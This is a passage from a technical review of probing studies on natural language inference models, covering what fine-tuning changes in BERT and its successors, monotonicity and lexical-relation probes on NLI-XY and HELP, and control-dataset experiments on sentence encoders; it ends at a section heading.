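One difference was still large enough to stand out when Kim and colleagues split the negation task by type of negation. On pairs negated with "not", the NLI encoder reached 53%, compared with 43% for the untrained encoder and at most 42% for the other six. On pairs negated with antonyms, such as "clean" for "dirty", it scored 65%, the same as the untrained encoder. NLI training thus seems to have helped with the word "not" rather than with opposites in general. Individual annotators scored above 80% on both kinds of pair.

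### What fine-tuning changes in BERT

BERT made it easier to ask what NLI training adds, because researchers could probe the same network before and after fine-tuning. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) did this in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, using a 12-layer BERT and eight edge probing tasks.

After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, all eight scores fell slightly. The score for constituent labels fell by 2.2 points from 84.4, and the other seven fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points, which is about the variation between fine-tuning runs. A BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the pretrained one. Fine-tuning did not add linguistic information on these eight properties, and Merchant and colleagues conclude that it does not make BERT lose the linguistic information from its pretraining.

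To find where the network had changed, they compared it with the original layer by layer, using a method from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. They ran the same text through both networks and picked 5,000 tokens. Within each network, they computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of tokens. They then correlated the two lists of similarities. The correlation is 1 if both networks arrange the tokens the same way, even if the vectors are different.

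Fine-tuning on MultiNLI hardly changed the layers near the input. On Wikipedia sentences, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. The vectors for MultiNLI pairs changed more, but still mostly in the top layers. Fine-tuning on dependency parsing, by contrast, changed the network from about the fourth or fifth layer upwards.

Part of this pattern may come from the training procedure, since the layers closest to the output receive the strongest corrections. Merchant and colleagues therefore also tested how many layers the task needs. When they froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same as long as the last two layers could change. When they removed the upper layers instead, three attention layers were enough for comparable accuracy. They infer that most MultiNLI pairs need only shallow processing.

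Later studies confirmed that the top layers change most, but found larger losses. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, used linear probes for parts of speech, phrase boundaries and semantic tags. For most fine-tuning tasks, BERT's scores stayed level up to layer 9. The exception was MultiNLI, where scores began to fall between layers 5 and 7. RoBERTa and XLNet, two successors of BERT, lost information from about layer 5 whatever the task. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

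Durrani and colleagues also ranked individual neurons by how much weight a part-of-speech probe gave them, then trained new probes on only the top or bottom 5%. Before fine-tuning, probes on the bottom 5% were over 90% accurate in all three models, so the information was highly redundant. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, accuracy from the bottom 5% fell by one point in BERT (to 93.9%), but from 95.3% to 84.8% in RoBERTa and from 91.2% to 41.1% in XLNet. Accuracy from the top 5% fell by less than two points in every model, so XLNet still encoded part of speech, but in far fewer neurons.

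Durrani and colleagues also removed half of RoBERTa's layers. The model scored 86.4% on MultiNLI with all its layers, 84.4% without the top six, and 61.6% without the bottom six. They attribute the larger drop to the loss of the linguistic knowledge in the lower layers. But those layers compute many other things that RoBERTa may need, so the drop is weak evidence that the model relies on parts of speech or phrase boundaries in particular.

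The amount of fine-tuning matters as well. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI subsets of different sizes and used linear probes for some of the ten properties listed above. For swapped words, the pretrained model scored 75.9% at layer 7 and 83.2% at layer 12. For replaced words, it scored 62.4% at layer 12. The table shows how many points it lost:

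| MultiNLI training pairs | Accuracy on MultiNLI (%) | Swapped words, layer 7 | Swapped words, layer 12 | Replaced words, layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 393,000 | 83.2 | −7.9 | −19.5 | −7.1 |
| 7,000 | 73.7 | −1.7 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| 2,500 | 68.6 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | 60.2 | −0.8 | −3.1 | −1.6 |

The number of weight updates during training drives the loss, not the variety of the examples. When Mehrafarin and colleagues trained models on the small subsets for as many updates as on the full dataset, the scores for swapped words came within about 2.5 points of each other at every layer they tested. This is a problem for any survey that compares fine-tuning tasks. MultiNLI has 46 times as many examples as CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so a difference between models trained on them may reflect the length of training more than the content of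 the task.

A loss of 19.5 points is much larger than the losses of at most 2.2 points that Merchant and colleagues found, although both groups fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT on all of MultiNLI and reached almost the same accuracy. The groups used different probes, which may explain the gap. An edge probe labels particular words from their vectors, while the probe for swapped words classifies a whole sentence as intact or not. The edge probes were also small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. Fine-tuning seems to have left the information about individual words mostly in place and made the information about word order much harder to extract from the top layer.

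The layer matters in newer models too. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) summarises earlier findings that the lower layers of early transformers capture word forms, the middle layers syntax and the upper layers meaning. It also cites evidence that abstract features emerge in earlier layers in models like Llama and OLMo. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 54,000 probing evaluations on Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3. In every model, probes performed better on intermediate layers than on the final layer, and better on another component within the layer than on the layer's output, which is the usual choice. Surveys that probe only the final layer's output may therefore underestimate what a model encodes, and by different amounts for different models.

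### Seven tasks from symbolic inference systems

Parts of speech and swapped words have no clear connection to inference. Chen and Gao (2022), in *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, chose their properties by studying four logic-based NLI systems and listing the information that those systems need. They arrived at seven tasks:

| Task | What the probe must find | Example |
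| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic graph | How two words are linked, as concept, relation or modifier | "young" modifies "boy" |
| Contradiction signature | The words that make two sentences contradict each other | "haven't beaten anybody yet" and "defeats Germany" |
| Monotonicity | Whether each word is in an upward context, a downward one or neither | "workers" in "All workers joined" is downward |
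| Lexical alignment | Which word in the premise supports a word in the hypothesis | "saxophone", not "man", supports "instrument" |
| Anaphora alignment | Which noun a pronoun refers to | In "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash", "he" is the customer |
| Sentiment alignment | Which remark supports a statement of opinion | "It was terrible!" supports "did not like the restaurant" |
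| Relational knowledge | Which phrase supports a factual statement | "is a current NBA star" supports "plays in the NBA" |

The study ran a linear probe and a multilayer probe with one hidden layer on five pretrained models, the newest of which was DeBERTa. None of the models had yet been fine-tuned on NLI. Each table cell gives the linear probe's score, then the multilayer probe's, in per cent. The baseline is the best of four sets of static word vectors, one of which is random.

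| Task | Baseline | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic graph | 71.3 | 91.8 / 90.7 | 88.9 / 89.3 | 88.9 / 91.5 | 89.6 / 90.1 | 93.4 / 92.3 |
| Contradiction signature | 42.4 | 58.5 / 91.6 | 51.6 / 91.0 | 52.2 / 92.5 | 48.4 / 91.9 | 78.5 / 92.9 |
| Monotonicity | 51.9 | 48.5 / 58.1 | 44.9 / 57.4 | 42.8 / 50.1 | 38.1 / 55.4 | 54.9 / 65.7 |
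| Lexical alignment | 60.6 | 57.4 / 89.0 | 55.5 / 88.8 | 61.4 / 87.2 | 66.2 / 88.9 | 83.8 / 91.0 |
| Anaphora alignment | 51.3 | 49.8 / 61.5 | 50.2 / 77.6 | 49.4 / 87.0 | 49.8 / 88.6 | 51.8 / 85.2 |
| Sentiment alignment | 51.3 | 56.3 / 67.1 | 51.2 / 67.4 | 47.5 / 66.1 | 46.1 / 65.7 | 42.8 / 63.0 |
| Relational knowledge | 52.2 | 62.8 / 70.9 | 62.1 / 69.0 | 62.3 / 70.9 | 62.9 / 70.2 | 65.6 / 72.9 |

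The choice of probe can reverse the conclusion. On lexical alignment, BERT-base scores 57.4% with the linear probe, below the 60.6% for static word vectors. A researcher using only that probe would conclude that BERT does not encode which words support each other. But BERT-base scores 89.0% with the multilayer probe, which suggests that it encodes this very well. DeBERTa's lead over BERT-base also shrinks, from 26.4 points with the linear probe to 2.0 with the multilayer probe. On the semantic graph, the two probes agree to within three points for every model, so a linear classifier can extract the information there.

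Chen and Gao prefer the multilayer probe. They argue that linear probes underestimate semantic information, and that the usual concern about larger probes memorising labels does not apply because selectivity stayed high. For BERT-base on lexical alignment, selectivity was 7.3 with the linear probe and 38.8 with the multilayer one. Subtracting these from the accuracies shows that both probes scored about 50% on random labels, the same as guessing.

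That is weaker support than it looks, because random labels are a trivial control when most test pairs are new. Some of the selectivity figures also cannot be right. For monotonicity with the linear probe, RoBERTa-large has an accuracy of 38.1% and a selectivity of 43.0, which would require a negative accuracy on the random labels.

A fairer test would be to run the multilayer probe on the static word vectors too. The published table has only one score for each baseline, but Chen and Gao did make this comparison when they used the method of Pimentel and colleagues to estimate how much more information each model holds than the best word vectors. They report a gain of 1.16 for BERT-base on lexical alignment. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, so the true gain cannot exceed one bit. An estimate above that means the probe on the word vectors did worse than assigning equal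 probabilities to both labels. BERT-base probably holds more information about alignment than static vectors do, but this figure overstates the difference.

The probes failed most clearly on monotonicity. Even the multilayer probe beat the baseline by only a few points in most models, and it fell below the baseline in RoBERTa-base. Depending on the model, the probes correctly labeled 59% to 79% of words in upward contexts, but only 44% to 63% of words in downward contexts and 9% to 27% of words in neither. This pattern resembles the tendency of NLI models to treat every context as upward, although these models had not yet been trained for NLI. The data may account for some of the difficulty, since an automatic tool produced the training labels, while the test set has manually checked labels and deliberately difficult sentences.

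Chen and Gao then repeated the probing on versions of the five models that had been through fine-tuning on MultiNLI. They did this for only three tasks, those where the pretrained models had shown little or no advantage. Each cell gives the best accuracy before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Monotonicity | Sentiment alignment | Relational knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 58.1 → 60.9 | 67.1 → 79.8 | 70.9 → 81.4 |
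| BERT-large | 57.4 → 60.2 | 67.4 → 77.6 | 69.0 → 80.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.1 → 59.4 | 66.1 → 78.0 | 70.9 → 88.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.4 → 58.0 | 65.7 → 76.1 | 70.2 → 89.7 |
| DeBERTa | 65.7 → 68.7 | 63.0 → 78.9 | 72.9 → 89.6 |

Sentiment alignment and relational knowledge improved by at least 10 points in every model. Monotonicity improved by about 3 points in four models and by 9.3 in RoBERTa-base, which had started lowest. Chen and Gao suggest that MultiNLI may contain too few examples that depend on monotonicity for a model to learn it.

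The gains on sentiment alignment and relational knowledge are large, and both properties have an obvious role in inference. Chen and Gao tested these properties before and after fine-tuning, so the gains are also evidence about the effect of training. But because they did not retest the other four tasks, their results cannot show whether fine-tuning also made some information harder to decode, as it did for word order in BERT. They also give no selectivity scores for the fine-tuned models.

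### What a rise in probe accuracy can mean

Chen and Gao describe such gains as knowledge that the model has acquired, but Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) give a reason for caution in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller relative called ALBERT on several tasks, including RTE, an entailment dataset with only about 2,500 training pairs. They then probed each model in two ways, using either the CLS vector or the average of all the token vectors.

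Fine-tuning on RTE improved RoBERTa's score on the clause-order task, as one might expect if entailment requires an understanding of discourse. But the improvement was negligible with the average vector instead of the CLS vector. Similarly, after fine-tuning on CoLA, RoBERTa's score for swapped words rose by a mean of 5.4 points across the upper six layers with the CLS vector, but by only 1.7 with the average vector.

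A likely explanation is that fine-tuning gathered information already in the other tokens' vectors into the vector that the head receives. In support of this, Mosbach and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on CoLA, the CLS position in the last three layers drew on a wider range of tokens. They also caution that a fall in accuracy may mean either that the information is gone or only that a linear probe can no longer separate it.

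Chen and Gao probed the vectors of words and phrases, so this explanation may not fit their gains, but another might. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart and otherwise largely preserves their arrangement. If a property tends to occur with one of the NLI labels, this separation could make the property easier to decode even if the model has learned nothing about the property itself. This might happen with sentiment alignment, because whether a remark supports a statement of opinion is closely tied to whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

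Even if a gain reflects new information, the model may not use it. Merchant and colleagues found that syntactic information was almost as easy to decode after fine-tuning as before, although earlier error analyses had shown that fine-tuned models often ignore syntax and rely on cues such as word overlap. They suggest that the features are present but do not always affect the predictions. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) notes more generally that it is unclear whether the knowledge that probes uncover contributes at all to a pretrained model's success when it is fine-tuned on a new task.

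Chen and Gao never altered the information about sentiment alignment to see whether the NLI labels changed, so BERT-base's rise from 67.1% to 79.8% also does not show how much the classification head relies on that information, if at all.

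## Probing for the ingredients of a known inference rule

Monotonicity and the lexical relation, unlike sentiment alignment, affect the label in a known way, so researchers can check a model's probe scores for them against its answers. In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, Rozanova and colleagues probed six models for both properties and compared the scores with how well the models applied the natural-logic rule.

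### The NLI-XY dataset

For this purpose they built NLI-XY, a dataset that crosses sentence contexts with word pairs. For example, the context "There are no … yet" takes "students" in the premise and "first-year students" in the hypothesis. The contexts come from the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which Yanaka and colleagues assembled from crowdsourced sentences and linguistics publications. Every context is upward or downward monotone, and the word pairs cover all three lexical relations, so the rule given earlier determines each label.

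Monotonicity and the lexical relation are independent by construction, so a probe cannot predict one from the other. This design produces some very odd sentences. In one pair, "All fruit study English" entails "All strawberries study English" because "all" is downward monotone in that position.

The data are split 30/20/50 into training, development and test sets, and no context or word pair appears in more than one set. A probe therefore cannot succeed by memorising whole contexts. However, operators such as "no" recur across contexts, so a probe could still rely on neighbouring words, as Kunz and Kuhlmann warned.

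### Accuracy at maximum selectivity

Rozanova and colleagues joined the vectors of the inserted words and trained twenty linear probes of varying complexity on them. One common way to vary a linear probe's complexity is to change how heavily large weights are penalised during training. They also ran a control task, chose the probe with the highest selectivity and reported its accuracy on the real labels, which they call accuracy at maximum selectivity. For the three ELMo probes in the earlier selectivity table, this method would mean choosing the linear probe and reporting 97.2%, even though the probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3%.

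Choosing the most selective probe may make little difference on NLI-XY. Every context and word pair in the test portion is new, so accuracy on random labels would probably stay near chance for all twenty probes, and the most selective probe would usually be the most accurate one. The split, rather than the control task, would then protect against memorising.

### Extra training on HELP

Three of the six models were pretrained transformers that had been trained for NLI: RoBERTa-large and BART-large on MultiNLI, and BERT-base on SNLI. The other three were the same models with further training on a dataset called HELP.

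HELP was meant to fill a gap in the usual training data. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in the whole MultiNLI training set. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *HELP*, generated about 36,000 new pairs automatically:

1. Take a sentence that contains an operator such as "every", "no" or "if" from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of grammatically annotated texts.
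2. Use the annotation to find the operator's arguments and work out whether each is in an upward or a downward position.
3. Replace a word in one argument with a more general or more specific one from the WordNet dictionary, or delete a modifier. The position and the type of change determine the label.
4. Swap premise and hypothesis to get another pair.

The resulting dataset has 21,192 downward pairs and 7,784 upward pairs, and the rest cover other cases. The automatic replacements are often clumsy. Yanaka and colleagues checked 500 pairs by hand and found 146 unnatural. In one, "You have no driving experience" became "You have no driving happening".

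Training on HELP can lower a model's accuracy outside downward contexts. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* reports that it raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MED's downward items from 25.8% to 86.3%, but lowered its accuracy on upward items from 82.1% to 64.5%. Accuracy on the SNLI test set, with contradiction and neutral merged into one label, fell from 93.1% to 74.4%. When Yanaka and colleagues mixed HELP into the MultiNLI training data, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so RoBERTa's larger drops probably come from training on HELP alone as the last step.

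### What the probes found

The table gives results for three of the six models, in per cent:

| Model | Monotonicity probe | Lexical-relation probe | Accuracy on NLI-XY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 59 | 84 | 59.01 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI then HELP | 84 | 76 | 80.68 |
| BERT, SNLI | 73 | 51 | 49.09 |

Before RoBERTa was trained on HELP, a probe could readily decode the lexical relation from its word vectors but did only slightly better than guessing on monotonicity. Consistent with this, RoBERTa's accuracy on NLI-XY is a little lower than a model would get on the test portion by always answering "non-entailment" (59.5%) or by treating every context as upward (60.2%). Its large gap between upward and downward items on MED suggests that it treats every context as upward. Using different data and a three-class probe, Chen and Gao also found monotonicity hard to decode from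 a RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI.

After training on HELP, RoBERTa's monotonicity score rose by 25 points and its accuracy on NLI-XY by almost 22. This is the study's best evidence because it compares one model before and after a known change in training. It supports the claim that the training made monotonicity easier to decode from these vectors. RoBERTa may also have learned to use monotonicity, but the result does not establish this, because the training could have improved the vectors and the answers separately.

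Two problems also cast doubt on whether the probe detected monotonicity in the full sense. MED's crowdsourced premises and HELP's premises both come from the Parallel Meaning Bank, so RoBERTa may have trained on some of the contexts that later appeared in NLI-XY. The split only separates the contexts used to train the probe from those used to test it. HELP may also teach a cruder rule than monotonicity. Yanaka and colleagues found that adding HELP to BERT's training data lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 28.7% on MED items where two downward operators cancel out. This would be expected if the model had learned to reverse its answer whenever it detects a downward operator. If RoBERTa learned the same shortcut, a monotonicity probe would still score well on contexts with one operator.

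### Six models and two exceptions

In 2023, Rozanova and colleagues described monotonicity and the lexical relation as features already known to correlate with better performance on NLI-XY. For monotonicity, the correlation across the six models of 2021 is only about 0.42. With so few models, it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The six models are also not independent, since three are further-trained copies of the other three. Most of the apparent agreement comes from RoBERTa.

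BART is one exception. Its accuracy on NLI-XY was close to RoBERTa's before training on HELP and rose afterwards, but its monotonicity score hardly changed. BART may already have encoded monotonicity in the vectors of the inserted words and learned from HELP to use it. Or HELP may have changed the information in other tokens' vectors, which the probe did not use. In either case, a flat probe score is not evidence that training failed to affect how a model handles monotonicity.

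An experiment on the models' inputs confirms that BART's behaviour changed. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023) replaced either the context or the word pair in NLI-XY examples and counted how often the model's answer changed. A good model's answer should change only when the replacement changes the correct label. After training on HELP, BART and RoBERTa were the most sensitive of eight models to context changes that altered the correct label. A RoBERTa trained on four standard NLI datasets was among the least sensitive, so HELP's benefit does not come simply from having more data.

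The same experiment complicates the result for lexical relations. RoBERTa's lexical-relation score fell from 84% to 76% after HELP, yet its handling of word pairs improved:

| Model | Answer changed when it should (%) | Answer changed when it should not (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI then HELP | 75.4 | 27.6 |
| BART, MultiNLI | 61.8 | 34.2 |
| BART, MultiNLI then HELP | 76.6 | 26.8 |
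| BERT, SNLI | 35.0 | 34.1 |

The study presents this as evidence that HELP improves how models handle word relations, which the probing results had given no reason to expect. But some of the gain could come from handling contexts better. Suppose the context is "I did not eat any …" and the word pair changes from raspberries and bread to fruit and raspberries, so that the correct label changes from non-entailment to entailment. A model that treats every context as upward predicts non-entailment both times, even if it represents raspberries as a kind of fruit. If training leads such a model to treat this context as downward, it will predict both labels correctly without representing the words any better.

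BERT is the other exception. Before training on HELP, its monotonicity score is 14 points above RoBERTa's, but its accuracy on NLI-XY is 10 points lower, and worse than always answering "non-entailment". A simple explanation is that the rule needs both properties and BERT has only one of them in a usable form. Its lexical-relation score is 51%, compared with 84% for RoBERTa, and it hardly distinguishes relevant changes of word pair from irrelevant ones (last row of the table above). If so, BERT's poor accuracy is weak evidence about whether it uses monotonicity.

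NLI training may also contribute little to BERT's monotonicity score. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) reports that probes can decode monotonicity from language models with no NLI training. NPIs are negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that are acceptable only in downward contexts. Probes could still decode monotonicity from models whose training text contained no NPIs.

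There is some doubt about the BERT model because its accuracy is low on SNLI, the dataset it was trained on. Its two-label accuracy is 76.6% in the 2023 experiment on inputs and 40.8% in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, both below the 84.5% that a bidirectional LSTM had reached years earlier on the harder three-label version. Rozanova and colleagues warn that published NLI models number their labels differently and that mismatches are possible. A mismatch would lower the measured accuracy without affecting the probe scores.

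The numbering of the head's outputs probably does not explain everything, however. Yanaka and colleagues independently tested a BERT model trained on SNLI, and it also did badly on MED, scoring 50.1% on upward items and 46.8% on downward ones. When Rozanova and colleagues later trained a new probe to predict the correct NLI-XY label directly from BERT's CLS vector, it reached only 42.4%. This probe learned from the correct labels, so the numbering could not have affected it.

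That probe's failure is understandable, because no linear classifier can apply the rule to every case if the vector encodes monotonicity and the lexical relation separately. Changing the context from upward to downward has to lower the entailment score for raspberries → fruit and raise it for fruit → raspberries, but a linear classifier would shift both scores in the same direction. The encoder has to combine the two properties before the vector reaches a linear head, so high probe scores for both properties would not guarantee correct answers, even if the model's head used both.

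### Word vectors or the CLS vector

All the 2021 scores come from the vectors of the inserted words. In 2023, Rozanova and colleagues moved the probe to the final layer's CLS vector, because they wanted to remove information from the vector that the head receives. They report that the same properties are detectable there "to a comparable standard". For some models, though, the scores are quite different (in per cent):

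| Model | Monotonicity, word vectors | Monotonicity, CLS | Lexical relation, word vectors | Lexical relation, CLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 59 | 75.44 | 84 | 80.39 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI then HELP | 84 | 87.65 | 76 | 80.58 |
| BERT, SNLI | 73 | 81.09 | 51 | 60.26 |

Before RoBERTa is fine-tuned on HELP, its word vectors suggest that it hardly encodes monotonicity, but a probe on its CLS vector classifies three in four contexts correctly. With the CLS vector, the gain from HELP is 12 points instead of 25, and the apparent loss of lexical information disappears. Some of what looked like new knowledge in the word vectors may therefore have been in the CLS vector already.

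The two studies also differ in their probes and metrics. The 2023 study used linear support vector machines, a different kind of linear classifier, and reported plain accuracies rather than accuracies at maximum selectivity. Determining how much of the 16-point difference for RoBERTa is due to position would require testing the same probes at both positions. Until then, a statement such as "RoBERTa does not encode monotonicity" needs to specify the position and the probe used.

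The CLS results also include a RoBERTa model with two rounds of extra training, first on classifying contexts as upward or downward and then on inference. It scored about 80% on NLI-XY, the same as the version trained only on HELP. Its monotonicity score was also similar, at 89.8%, but its lexical-relation score was 62.7%, about 18 points lower than the HELP-only model's. Two models can thus apply the rule equally well even when one of the rule's ingredients is much harder to decode from one of them.

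For the original RoBERTa, a probe trained to predict the correct NLI-XY label from the CLS vector reached 73.6% accuracy, while the model's own classification head reached only 57.4%. The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on NLI-XY examples and the head was trained on MultiNLI, which has only 77 downward inferences. Even so, the vector contained information that would have allowed considerably better answers than the head gave.

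## Training models that do not need the property

A vector may hold useful information that the head fails to use, and it may also hold information that is useless for the task. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by training encoders on NLI data in which a chosen property could not help predict the label, then probing for that property. If high probe accuracy meant that a model relied on a property, the probe should do much worse on these encoders than on ordinary ones.

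### Control datasets

They call this kind of training data a control dataset. It changes what the NLI model learns from but leaves the probe's labels unchanged, whereas Hewitt and Liang's similarly named control task randomises those labels.

To build one, Ravichander and colleagues kept only the MultiNLI pairs in which both sentences had the same value of the property throughout the dataset. In ordinary data, a premise in the past tense and a hypothesis in the present might hint at the label. If every main verb is in the past tense, its tense cannot distinguish entailment from contradiction or neutral. They used a parser to label the sentences and kept the value that left the most data:

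| Property | Value kept | Training pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (full MultiNLI) | – | 392,702 |
| Tense of the main verb | Past | 69,652 |
| Number of the subject | Singular | 102,452 |
| Number of the object | Singular | 43,178 |

A smaller training set could by itself change the encoder, so for each control dataset they also drew an ordinary MultiNLI sample of the same size.

They trained four sentence encoders of the older design. The simplest, CBOW (continuous bag of words), adds up the word vectors and ignores word order. The other three are bidirectional LSTMs. One averages its states over the words, one takes the highest value in each dimension, and one keeps the final state. All four started from GloVe, a set of pretrained static word vectors, and adjusted those vectors during training. The probe data came from Conneau and colleagues. Each cell below gives probe accuracy (%)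 after the encoder's ordinary training, then after its training on the control dataset. Guessing would give 50%.

| Encoder | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBOW | 82.36 / 82.20 | 76.55 / 75.69 | 75.49 / 74.38 |
| LSTM, average | 82.93 / 82.79 | 79.53 / 78.81 | 76.11 / 75.48 |
| LSTM, highest value | 81.14 / 81.04 | 78.56 / 79.51 | 74.79 / 72.44 |
| LSTM, final state | 80.43 / 78.44 | 81.52 / 78.90 | 72.65 / 72.82 |

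For the averaging LSTM, making tense useless lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.14 points. Across all twelve comparisons, the probe's accuracy was on average 0.8 points higher with ordinary training. The largest advantage was 2.6 points, and in two comparisons ordinary training gave lower accuracy. The published figures include no measure of variation between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

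The encoders trained on control datasets were also competent at NLI. On test pairs in the past tense, the averaging LSTM scored 65.08% after control training and 63.53% after ordinary training. Control training gave the higher score in eleven of the twelve comparisons, which Ravichander and colleagues take to confirm that the task no longer required the property. Control training was likely to have some advantage anyway, because the test pairs were more like the control datasets than like ordinary MultiNLI.

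The small gaps in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody knows how much representing tense helps a model on ordinary MultiNLI. If it hardly helps, neither training set would have pushed the encoder much towards representing tense, and similar scores would be expected. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable record of which linguistic skills a real dataset requires. The level of the scores is stronger evidence, because a probe could recover tense about 80% of the time from encoders that apparently did not need it.

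These models may still have had some use for tense. The parser-based labels agreed with Conneau and colleagues' tense labels on only 89.37% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense data. The method also fixes only the main verb's tense, so verbs in subordinate clauses could still vary, and a model might have had some reason to distinguish them. In the probing data, the other verbs usually share the main verb's tense, so a probe for that tense could benefit from information about theirs.

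### The contribution of pretrained word vectors

CBOW has no layer that processes words in context, yet the probe decodes tense from it about as well as from the LSTMs. This suggests that the word vectors supply nearly all the information needed to decode tense.

To test this, Ravichander and colleagues trained the encoders on MultiNLI again, starting from either GloVe or random word vectors. The table gives probe accuracies for GloVe, then for random vectors, in per cent:

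| Encoder | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBOW | 83.74 / 60.14 | 76.91 / 67.01 | 75.40 / 64.71 |
| LSTM, average | 82.48 / 61.40 | 76.53 / 67.68 | 72.29 / 63.87 |
| LSTM, highest value | 78.34 / 62.89 | 73.96 / 69.51 | 68.53 / 62.84 |
| LSTM, final state | 74.61 / 62.96 | 71.82 / 67.45 | 69.27 / 61.32 |

With random word vectors instead of GloVe, the averaging LSTM lost about two-thirds of its margin over guessing on tense and about a third on subject number. This makes sense because the probe is tested on different words from those it was trained on. A probe that has learned from "walked" can classify "repaired" only if the two vectors have something in common. GloVe's training on a large corpus gives past-tense verbs similar vectors, while random vectors have nothing in common until NLI training makes them similar.

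The result does not show exactly how much of the information comes from GloVe and how much from NLI training. Ravichander and colleagues point out that NLI training might teach some of what GloVe already supplies, and that this contribution would not show up in an encoder that starts from GloVe. The averaging LSTM with random vectors was also worse at NLI, at 63.3% compared with 70.0%.

They then repeated the control experiment with random word vectors. For the averaging LSTM, the probe scored 63.75% on tense after ordinary training and 63.07% after training on past-tense pairs only. Across the four encoders and three properties, scores after the two kinds of training never differed by more than two points. Removing GloVe lowered all the scores, but whether the property was useful for the task still made almost no difference.

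Ravichander and colleagues conclude that the models still encode the properties, since all the scores are above 50%. For tense, 50% is easy to exceed. A classifier that uses only word statistics does much better, so a score of 63% may reflect little more than sentence length and a few frequent words. The comparison also lacks an encoder with random word vectors and no NLI training, which would show how much of the remaining accuracy is due to the architecture and the probe.

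*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns that missing baseline into a significance test. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to photographs in a dead fish.) The researcher trains the same probe on B copies of the network with random weights and counts the copies, k, on which the probe does at least as well as on the trained network. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 100 random copies of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of the pretrained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer.

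### A task made of letters

With real sentences, it is hard to guarantee that a property is useless for inference. Ravichander and colleagues therefore invented an inference task in which the premise and hypothesis are strings of up to 30 letters. Every string begins with a or b, and the premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter. For example, "a" entails "ab" but not "ba". The probe predicts whether a string contains the letter c, which does not affect entailment.

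They created four versions of the data by inserting c at a random position after the first letter. They trained an LSTM on 20,000 pairs from each version and probed its final state. The last column gives the probe's accuracy on new strings for an LSTM with 200 hidden units, where always giving the commoner answer would score 50.2%:

| Version | Strings that contain c | What c gives away | Probe accuracy (%) |
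| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | A random half of premises and hypotheses | Nothing | 90.3 |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with a | The premise's first letter | 93.6 |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses that begin with a | The first letter of each string | 91.1 |
| Full | Both strings of every entailed pair | The label | 100.0 |

The LSTM solved the inference task perfectly in all four versions. The property c is useless for the task only in the noise version, where the probe still detects it nine times out of ten. In the uncorrelated version, c does not predict the label by itself, but a model could use it to identify the premise's first letter and compare that letter with the hypothesis.

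Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding, meaning that the representation encodes a property the task does not require. In the letter task, an LSTM updates its state with every letter, so a c in the middle of a string will usually leave some trace in the final state. To give the right label, the model only has to preserve the first letter in a form the head can use. Two strings with the same first letter can have quite different final states, as long as the head gives both the correct label.

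When Ravichander and colleagues varied the LSTM from 10 to 600 hidden units, its accuracy on the inference task hardly changed, but the probe did worse on the smaller models. A small vector has less room for information that the task does not need. If the same holds for real encoders, large ones should be especially likely to encode such information.

The size of the probe mattered less. The probes had one or two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units, and the larger ones were not consistently better. Every probe detected c well above chance, so the result does not depend on an unusually powerful probe.

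The letter experiment shows that a representation can hold information its task does not require. Ravichander and colleagues also say that models *learn* to encode such properties, but this is harder to establish without an untrained LSTM for comparison, because random recurrent weights might preserve traces of c just as well.

### Does training erase what it does not need?

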